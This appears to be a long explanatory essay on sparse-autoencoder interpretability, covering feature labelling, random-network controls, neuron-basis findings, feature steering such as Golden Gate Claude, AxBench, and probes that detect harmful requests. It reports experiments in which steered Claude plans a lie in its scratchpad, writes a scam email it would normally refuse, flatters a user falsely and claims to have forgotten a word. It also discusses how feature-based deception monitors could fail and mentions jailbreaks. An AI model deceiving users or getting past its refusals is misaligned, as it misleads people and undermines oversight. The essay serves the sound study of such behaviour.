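To show what a feature responds to, Templeton and colleagues drew examples from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. The first four features in their paper respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one studied, graded how well each feature's proposed label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 activations, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. It gave very good grades where the activation was strong. The team had chosen these four features for their straightforward meanings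 and warned that they were not representative.

In the best case studies, researchers did more than read examples. They also ran tests that a wrong label could easily have failed. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It responded again when the researchers made the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not when they made it in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so they labelled it as a feature for errors in code, adding that other features probably represent other kinds of error.

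### What a gallery of good features can show

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features. If only 1% of them had a clear meaning, there would still be 120,000 clear features to show. A reader who spent a minute on each would need 250 eight-hour days to see them all, and in that time would see none of the unclear ones.

The published examples could look the same whether 90% of the features were clean or far fewer. A gallery of good examples was almost certain to appear in either case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change what we believe about the typical feature. It does show that some clean features exist, which nobody could take for granted in 2023.

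A random sample of features is much more informative than the famous examples. A random sample of 100 should contain about one clean feature if 1% of all features are clean, and about 90 if 90% are. Both Anthropic teams ran tests of this kind, and those tests deserve more weight.

Bricken and colleagues had a co-author rate features and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored 412 ranges of activation strength, taken from 162 features and neurons, on a scale that ran up to 14. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not guess what the neuron represented. The team also asked Claude to predict, from a written explanation of a feature, which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

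Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each from examples, then used the explanation to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features, whose activations also matched their labels more closely.

These results make it very unlikely that only 1% of features were readable. They are still a long way from supporting a claim about every feature. Even if all 100 sampled features had been clean, 3% of the dictionary could have been bad, because a sample of 100 would miss every bad feature about 5% of the time:

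$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

Three per cent of 12 million features is 360,000. A scientist who wants to know whether the method usually works might not mind that, but an auditor would have to worry about what those features do.

Bricken and colleagues also left some features out of their rating of the one-layer model. They excluded 168 dead features and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples and had other odd properties, which together made up 11% of the dictionary. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, confirmed that a significant fraction of features were interpretable. But more than half of his features were active very rarely, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction, which he could not interpret. Leaving such features out was reasonable in a study of typical features, but an auditor could not do so, because a motive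 that rarely comes into play might show up only in a rarely active feature.

### Strong activations and weak ones

A label based on the strongest examples can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons seem to have one meaning in the texts that activate them most, but turn out to have several when we look at weaker activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites earlier work in which explanations of neurons also changed with the dataset. Researchers call such cases interpretability illusions, because the explanation looks convincing until someone checks it on other inputs.

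Bricken's team guarded against this by dividing each feature's activations into evenly spaced bands of strength and sampling from every band. This is much better than reading only the top examples, but it still underrepresents weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post by a researcher whose own team had trained SAEs, examined Claude's grades for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The grade at the median activation was "irrelevant". Judging by eye from the published graph, the researcher estimated that the label fitted less than 10% of the feature's activations.

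Templeton and colleagues had already noted that weak activations matched the label less well and that some were for other San Francisco landmarks. They were not very worried, because the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most. One of the researcher's collaborators replied similarly and suggested weighting each activation by its strength.

Both sides can be right. A feature might be active 100 times, eight times on the bridge at strength 10 and 92 times on other things at strength 0.5. Only 8% of its activations are about the bridge, but they account for 80 of the 126 units of total strength, or 63%. The label is then a decent description of what the feature mostly contributes to the model.

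The label is much less useful for triggering an alarm. The forum post's example is shutting a model down whenever the code-error feature is active. Most alarms would be false if the threshold were low, and a high threshold would miss some real errors. Features for deception would have the same problem.

An auditor also needs to know how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present. Templeton's team found this difficult to measure because it's hard to collect an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature activated strongly on all of them. But even the Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model failed to activate on the Arabic word for "the" in several random examples. A different Arabic feature was active instead, so a monitor that watched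 only the main feature would have missed those examples.

### What the dictionaries left out

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their catalogue was by choosing sets of concepts and looking for a feature for each. They gave Sonnet a phrase naming each concept and took the five features most active on the phrase's last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept.

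Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary evidently lacked dedicated features for some of the information the model had learned.

The missing concepts tended to be rare. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team found that a dictionary with $N$ live features had about an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that appears once in every $N$ tokens. The dictionary with 12 million live features should therefore have features for about half of the concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens. Finding a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens should take about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many. The training data would have to grow in proportion.

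A rare concept can still be visible through a combination of features. Templeton's team pointed out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Deception and ambition are common subjects in human writing, so they get features easily. The rule is more worrying for something specific and rare, such as a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave.

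The contents of a dictionary also depend on its size. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 22 safety-related features that Anthropic's paper listed from the smallest dictionary with the paper's list from the largest. Seven had a related feature on the second list, but 15 did not, including those for betrayal, surprise attacks and secret surveillance. A commenter objected that the published list was incomplete, and was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. The objection to the count is fair, but nobody outside Anthropic could determine whether those features were there.

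Researchers can also measure what a dictionary leaves out by replacing the real activations with the SAE's output and seeing how much the model's prediction error rises. Bricken and colleagues found that using the output of the 4,096-feature SAE raised the error 21% as much as deleting the layer did, so by this measure the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%, but it had 32 times as many features. The team expected each further gain to take more and more features.

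The loss was considerable in a large model too. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through its 16-million-feature SAE, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. These averages also don't show which abilities suffered.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots of apparent brain activity. A scan covers thousands of small regions, so a few will pass an ordinary statistical test by chance. When the group corrected for the number of tests, the spots disappeared. They argued that an impressive picture means little until we know what the same method produces when there is nothing to find.

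The argument applies directly to a search through millions of features. For interpretability researchers, the obvious control equivalent to the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Bricken and colleagues ran this control in 2023 by randomly shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to odd subsets of familiar kinds of text that the team could not make much sense of. They concluded that the trained model's activations had a richer structure than the text alone could supply.

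Other researchers later ran a similar test on randomly initialised transformers. By automatic measures, features from the random networks were about as interpretable as features from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that SAEs can produce spurious features. One suggested explanation is that text itself consists of sparse combinations of things, and a random network largely preserves this structure. Another is that random networks add similar structure.

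The two results are easier to reconcile if the automatic scores are too high. A feature that responds only to the word "span" can score well even in a network that has learned nothing, because the feature is easy to describe and its activity is easy to predict. A person looking for abstract concepts would notice that it responds only to a single word.

High average scores are therefore poor evidence that features reflect what a model has learned, but the best individual features are still good evidence of learned concepts. One feature recognised the same kind of bug in three programming languages, which nothing in a network with random weights could do. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text.

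### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test an SAE on artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. Some features appeared in one sample out of 16, others in only one out of about 300,000. The researchers set each SAE to learn exactly 3,200 features and use 20 at a time, to match the data.

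In a test of four SAE designs, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which OpenAI had used on GPT-4, recovered 43%.

With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of the variance, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore ignore the rarest 1,600 of the 3,200 features and still get almost the same score.

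Even when the team made all 3,200 features equally common, one design found only three of them while explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK found 99.9% of the features, so the information needed to recover them was present.

The results seriously undermine explained variance as a sign that a dictionary is complete. They also fit what Templeton's team had found in Sonnet, where common chemical elements had features and rare ones did not. But we can't infer from the experiment what share of Sonnet's real features Anthropic recovered. The experiment's artificial features appeared independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and none of the four designs was the one Anthropic had used. TopK's advantage also disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues moved to a real language model.

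For that part of the study, they compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In the best-known comparison, each feature's direction in the handicapped SAEs had to stay close to its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. For the scoring, a language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 100 other texts would activate it. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

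This handicap was milder than the word "random" suggests. The team required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between a feature's final and starting directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Such a feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore move the handicapped features much closer to a meaningful direction than chance would, and could also change which texts activated them.

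In a harsher comparison, the team assigned each feature a random, fixed direction in activation space to respond to, and trained only how strong a response had to be to count and what the feature added to the output. Most of these features did poorly, but roughly 30% still scored above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, that would be about 22,000, enough to fill a large gallery with features that respond to random directions.

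The handicapped SAEs also did well on a test of cause and effect, in which researchers try to change one thing a model says about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The SAEs whose features stayed near their starting directions scored 0.73, and the ordinary ones 0.72. When the directions could not move at all, the score fell to about 0.55–0.6. Letting the directions move therefore improved the score, but an SAE could get a respectable score without learning any directions.

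The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results when it describes the handicapped SAEs as matching the ordinary ones. Across 30 comparisons, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues fairly call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their controls show that a good score on these tests cannot certify a dictionary, because a dictionary with mostly random parts can score nearly as well. The controls do not establish whether a particular feature is real, which requires the more laborious kind of test that researchers ran on the Arabic and code-error features.

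### If neurons were readable all along

SAEs looked impressive partly because individual neurons seemed so hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition and could mostly study neurons directly. Some of that evidence came from a 2023 project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, in which researchers found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

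The new estimates, which treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", are very different from the earlier ones. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have branched out from one thing to the next. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

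Other groups have found supporting evidence. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. When they kept only the strongest 8% or so of neuron activations in the parts of one model they tested, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

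Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found a neuron in a Llama model that contributes "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its output is simple. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

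If these findings hold up, they strengthen the early hope that people can understand what is inside a neural network. An SAE is an approximation, and nobody knows how large its dictionary should be, whereas a model's neurons form a fixed list and together account for everything their layers compute, with no 35% left unexplained. Researchers would not need to use more computing power to find features than the developer used to train the model. They would still have to explain the attention heads, which Lieberum's team found difficult in Chinchilla.

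The findings make the early demonstrations look weaker. The main evidence that typical SAE features were good was that they scored higher than neurons, but poor tools and an unusually small model may explain much of why neurons scored low. Specialists may also have misread some of their central examples for years. Readers who became confident in 2024 because they thought experts had found the right units of analysis now have less reason to think so.

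The new work needs the same scrutiny as the old. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job, which were also the points in dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If 2% to 4% of poles are unexplained, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles. The John neuron also had an automatically written description, based on what activates it, that did not mention John. An auditor who relied on it would have missed what the neuron does.

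Explanations will not necessarily get shorter as models grow. The sparsity figures in Tigges's paper came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in prediction error. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

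## Changing a model's behaviour by turning features up or down

Templeton and colleagues set individual features to chosen strengths to test whether they affected Claude's answers as well as responding to text, a method they called feature steering. It produced the best-known early demonstration, a version of Claude that brought almost every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### How steering works

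Claude 3 Sonnet processes the text as usual up to its middle layer. There the SAE's encoder turns the activation into a list of feature strengths, and the researchers replace one of them with a number they choose. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the altered list. The researchers then add back the SAE's error, which is the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the remaining layers process the result. This happens at every token in both the user's question and Claude's answer.

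The team called this "clamping" a feature. They measured each setting in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text, so a feature clamped to 10× was set to ten times that maximum.

If $c$ is the chosen strength for feature $i$, the new activation is:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i}_{\text{altered reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\right)}_{\text{error}} = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

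The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ cancels out, so steering only moves the original activation along one feature's direction, and the other features in the dictionary make no difference. A successful experiment is therefore evidence about that direction, but not about how good or complete the rest of the dictionary is.

In the earlier toy example with two neurons, the activation was (3, 0.5) and feature B, with direction (−0.6, 0.8), was inactive. Suppose B's maximum on the training text is 2 and we clamp it to five times that, or 10. This adds (−6, 8) to the activation and gives (−3, 8.5). The new activation is about three times as long as the old one and points in a quite different direction. Perhaps no real text would produce it.

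Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features normally become active together, while the team was raising only one. They mostly used settings between −10× and 10×. At 100×, Claude typically stopped working properly and, for example, repeated the same token forever.

### Golden Gate Claude

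When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10×, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would recommend spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for pet names for a pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

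Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to play-act or trained it on extra examples, and called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The edit changed only one direction in the activations, but its effect on behaviour was imprecise, since it also changed the unrelated answer about the $10.

The demonstration was still a fair test of the feature's label. The researchers had worked out the label from texts that activated the feature, then turned the feature up in conversations where it was inactive. If the label had been badly wrong, Claude would probably have talked about something else.

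But this success was not very surprising. According to the historical notes in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), researchers had steered image generators in 2016 and language models in 2022 by adding directions to their activations, without needing a sparse autoencoder. Golden Gate Claude should therefore have changed readers' confidence in verification very little.

### Turning up deception, flattery and bugs

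The same paper applied steering to features that seemed relevant to safety.

| Feature | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Code error | 3× | Invented an error message for a correct program |
| Code error | −5× | Ignored a bug and gave the output of the corrected program |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Wrote a program that overran its memory and never freed it |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Called a user "an unmatched genius" for a saying that the user had not invented |
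| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, while thinking out loud in a scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email after normally refusing |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Inner conflict | 2× | Admitted that it could not forget a word |

The saying in the praise experiment was "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude pointed out politely that the phrase was old.

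The code experiments show in the most detail what a feature does. When the team set the code-error feature to −5× and added one extra input marker at the end of the prompt, Claude rewrote the program without the bug, although the team warned that this depended on the details of the prompt. In another experiment, they turned up a feature for addition while Claude read a function that multiplies. Claude gave the result for 1 and 2 as 3 instead of 2, and explained that the function returned their sum.

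The inner-conflict experiment came closest to catching a lie. The team asked Claude to forget a word, which such a model cannot do, and Claude claimed to have done it. The inner-conflict feature was active just before that answer. When the team clamped it to 2×, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. But the result comes from a single prompt, which the team picked because it reliably produced an untruth. They also knew the claim was false before they looked inside the model.

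Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A model needs some representation of deceit to summarise a detective story, so a feature for deceit is not evidence that the model is deceitful. Similarly, they said the racist abuse did not mean that Claude would write such things in normal operation. Steering had arguably forced it to do something it had been trained to resist.

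### What follows if steering works

Suppose Claude plans a lie when researchers turn up the secrecy feature. This shows that the feature can cause lying when it is abnormally strong. The researchers would need separate evidence for each of three further claims: that the model uses this feature when it lies of its own accord, that turning the feature down would stop it from lying, and that watching the feature would reveal its lies.

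The paper gives good evidence that the direction for each feature in the table can cause the behaviour. Most of that evidence is one or two striking conversations per feature, so we don't learn how often steering worked or what else it changed.

Steering is poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction for the behaviour, because it puts the model in a state that it may never reach on its own. Ablation is better evidence because it removes something that was already active. When Claude had to complete "John feels" after John had asked to be alone, the two features whose removal most affected the answer "sad" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The team also estimated which feature contributed most to "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine, and found a general feature for harmful activities. This suggests that Claude uses a safety-related feature in its ordinary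 work, but the team reported only steering for the secrecy feature.

The demonstrations hardly tested whether turning a feature down removes a dangerous behaviour. Negative settings made Claude overlook a bug and, in another case, drop its assistant persona and call itself a person. To correct the false claim about forgetting, the team turned other features up instead of turning a deception feature down. (Anthropic later tried suppression on a safety question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being in a test.)

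Suppressing one feature may also not be enough. The paper lists separate features for tricking people, institutions that mislead the public, pretending, and biding one's time, and a model could presumably deceive someone using any of them. Steering also leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, so a behaviour that depended on that error could survive.

Steering also cannot show that watching a feature would reveal a behaviour, because the researchers set the feature's strength themselves. A monitor needs the feature to become active when the model deceives someone and to remain inactive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues came closer to testing this when they asked Claude questions such as "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" and discarded the features that were also active on a question about the weather. Among the most active of those left were features for saying "I'm fine"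 insincerely, for ghosts and souls, and for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. A monitor that watched for the last of these would raise an alarm during small talk. The researchers suggested that this activation could be innocent, because Claude may use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

### AxBench

In early 2025 Wu and colleagues tested steering and detection on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of open SAEs for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the SAEs with other methods of producing or recognising those concepts.

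To test steering, they gave each model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths, choosing the best strength on half the instructions and scoring it on the other half. The answer had to work in the concept and still do what the instruction asked. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades:

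$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Fluent prose about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score 0 if it ignored the question.

Wu and colleagues tested detection on about 72 passages per concept. They measured how often each method scored a passage containing the concept higher than one without it, where guessing would give 0.5.

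| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

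To test prompting, the team had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put it before the user's request. Prompting beat SAE steering in 94.5% of comparisons. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. That method beat the SAEs in 58.7% of comparisons. Clamping, which Anthropic had used for steering, scored 0.088 on average, worse than adding the feature's direction at a fixed strength.

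The probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but left steering about the same. So a direction can be good for changing a behaviour without being good for detecting it, or the reverse. This is strong evidence against treating successful steering as a sign that a monitor would work.

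The results are less bad for SAEs than their ranking suggests. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatically written labels, which tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Prompting also has an advantage because developers trained the model to follow prompts. The detection scores are probably too high, since a language model wrote the passages and left enough telltale words for a simple word count to reach 0.914.

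The methods that beat the SAEs also need to know the concept in advance, and most of them learned it from 144 examples. Templeton and colleagues had made an informal comparison using far fewer. For each of seven cases where feature steering worked, they built an alternative direction from the one or two examples that had helped them find the feature. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. That may be a real advantage of SAEs, but choosing cases because the features had succeeded biased the comparison in favour of SAEs. The team wrote that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, as happened in AxBench.

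### Side effects

A few months after the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) replaced hand-picked conversations with multiple-choice tests. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. The model's scores on tests of general and medical knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5, which the team called the "sweet spot", but fell sharply outside that range. The study took its steering method from the earlier paper, so Golden Gate Claude's setting of 10 would lie outside the sweet spot.

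Inside the range, many features affected the model as their labels suggested. Turning a feature for opposition to abortion up from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and doing the same with a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points.

The same features also changed answers on other subjects. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9 points. A feature called "gender bias awareness" increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%, although its label could easily lead a reader to expect a decrease. The study suggested that measured gender bias rose because the model may have overemphasised gender, which the test then counted as bias.

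Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 cut the overall bias score by about 3% and the age-bias score by 17%, without making answers less accurate. But in a small additional experiment, ordinary prompts were about as effective and as well targeted as feature steering on questions about abortion and immigration.

Anthropic concluded that there was "a disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior". Researchers choose and label a feature by the texts that activate it, which does not guarantee that it will have a matching effect on the output. Someone who finds a deception feature by reading examples therefore can't assume that switching it off will stop the deception. The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its estimates were noisy because it sampled only ten answers per question. The exact percentages matter less than the fact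 that unpredicted effects appeared repeatedly.

Steering for safety can make other models less useful too. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a feature to make Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. The model also refused more safe ones and did worse on tests of facts and reasoning. Researchers who repeated Anthropic's work with open SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 got steering to work, but found it fragile. Success depended on which layer they steered, how strongly they steered it and what the surrounding text was about.

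### Choosing features by what they do

Defenders of steering can reply that even a clumsy intervention is better evidence than any number of correlations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes this argument about feature labels. A feature may seem to represent baseball only because of a quirk in the texts researchers used to label it. If turning the feature up makes the model write about baseball, that explanation becomes much less likely.

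They are right about labels, which is a good reason to take the Golden Gate feature more seriously than one labelled only from examples.

Later work also showed that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to how well it will steer, and that its influence on the model's output is a much better one. Choosing features by that influence improves steering considerably.

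Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. They checked how well each feature's activity matched each tag, dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, the chosen features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA finetuning in AxBench. They were nearly as good as prompting at getting the topic into the answer, but prompting had the better overall score.

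The two studies disagree about why better selection works. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the filter for influence on the output, performance fell only a little, so features chosen purely by what activated them still steered well. This may be because tags from human users provided more accurate labels than the automatic descriptions most researchers rely on. If so, what activates a feature is often more closely connected to what the feature does than AxBench suggested, which is encouraging for SAEs.

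But this is evidence about only the best features. The 50 matches came from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features using the features' published labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. Their method needs a large collection of reliably tagged texts, which is easy to find for baseball or cooking. To use it for deception, researchers would need many examples in which they already knew whether the model was deceiving someone.

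## Comparisons with simpler methods on tasks fixed in advance

In most of the early steering experiments, researchers decided what to change after seeing which features they had. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had expected this. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Sonnet paper appeared, he published ten forecasts of what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The Manifold prediction-market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them in full. The table restates them in plainer words and shows the points each earned under Casper's scoring rule.

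| Forecast | Probability | Did the paper do it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read the texts that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Researchers pick readable features and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task, such as debugging | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Finetuning through the SAE's features that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
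| A model that loses unwanted abilities when it runs through an SAE whose training text never showed them | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training text did show | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the training text did not show | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Using the SAE to flag abnormal cases without any examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
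| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Arbitrary edits, not chosen by looking at the features first | 5% | No | −0.05 |

The paper gained $1-p$ points for each forecast that came true and lost $p$ points for each that didn't, where $p$ was the forecast's probability. It gained 0.26 points from the three successes and lost 1 point from the seven failures, for a total of −0.74. This equals the 3 successes Casper saw minus the 3.74 he expected.

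Casper wrote that the paper underperformed his expectations, but the shortfall was small by his own numbers. If the seven less likely forecasts were independent, there was a 33% chance that none of them would come true. He had also said that two of them, finetuning through the SAE and the loss of unwanted abilities, would not really count as interpretability.

The forecasts are more useful as a record of what a sceptic already expected. Casper gave each of the first three demonstrations at least an 80% chance of success because earlier papers had done similar things, and wrote that none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. If a sceptic is 95% sure that a demonstration will succeed, its success can't be strong evidence against their doubts.

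### The streetlight charge

Casper called edits such as Golden Gate Claude "streetlight" demonstrations, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Anthropic's researchers had chosen their edits from the features they had already found. In a harder test, someone else would choose the edits, and the researchers would have to make them with the features they had. Casper suggested taking the list of edits from existing work on model editing. He also wanted a comparison with rival methods such as finetuning. The paper's only comparison was an informal one with directions built from one or two examples.

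One reader replied that this was too harsh, because it was important to know whether the method worked on large models, and independent researchers could run some of the other tests but not that one. Anthropic had also set out to answer that question, since nearly all earlier work had used small models. Casper himself praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" and conceded that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because an SAE takes so much computing power before anyone can make an edit.

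The reader was right about the paper's purpose. But by answering the question of scale, the paper removed only one reason SAEs might fail. It left open whether they do anything useful that a simpler method can't.

A question later posted on Manifold was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items on Casper's list by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no". Achieving eight would have required at least five of the seven hard items, so this outcome is compatible with real progress on some of them.

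Later in 2024, another prediction market gave SAEs a 63% chance of beating simpler methods on a practical task within a year, which Casper thought was too low. He also published a second list of forecasts about the next big SAE paper. A researcher at Google DeepMind objected that such forecasts depend too much on how a team divides its results into papers, and that a lab with one good practical result would probably publish it separately.

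### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported how well SAEs detected harmful user requests to a chatbot, a task that matters independently of interpretability.

The team compared two kinds of probe on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few features. The team expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of numbers.

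The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection. The team added jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, to some harmful requests. It also turned some prompts into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, such as listing synonyms for the key words.

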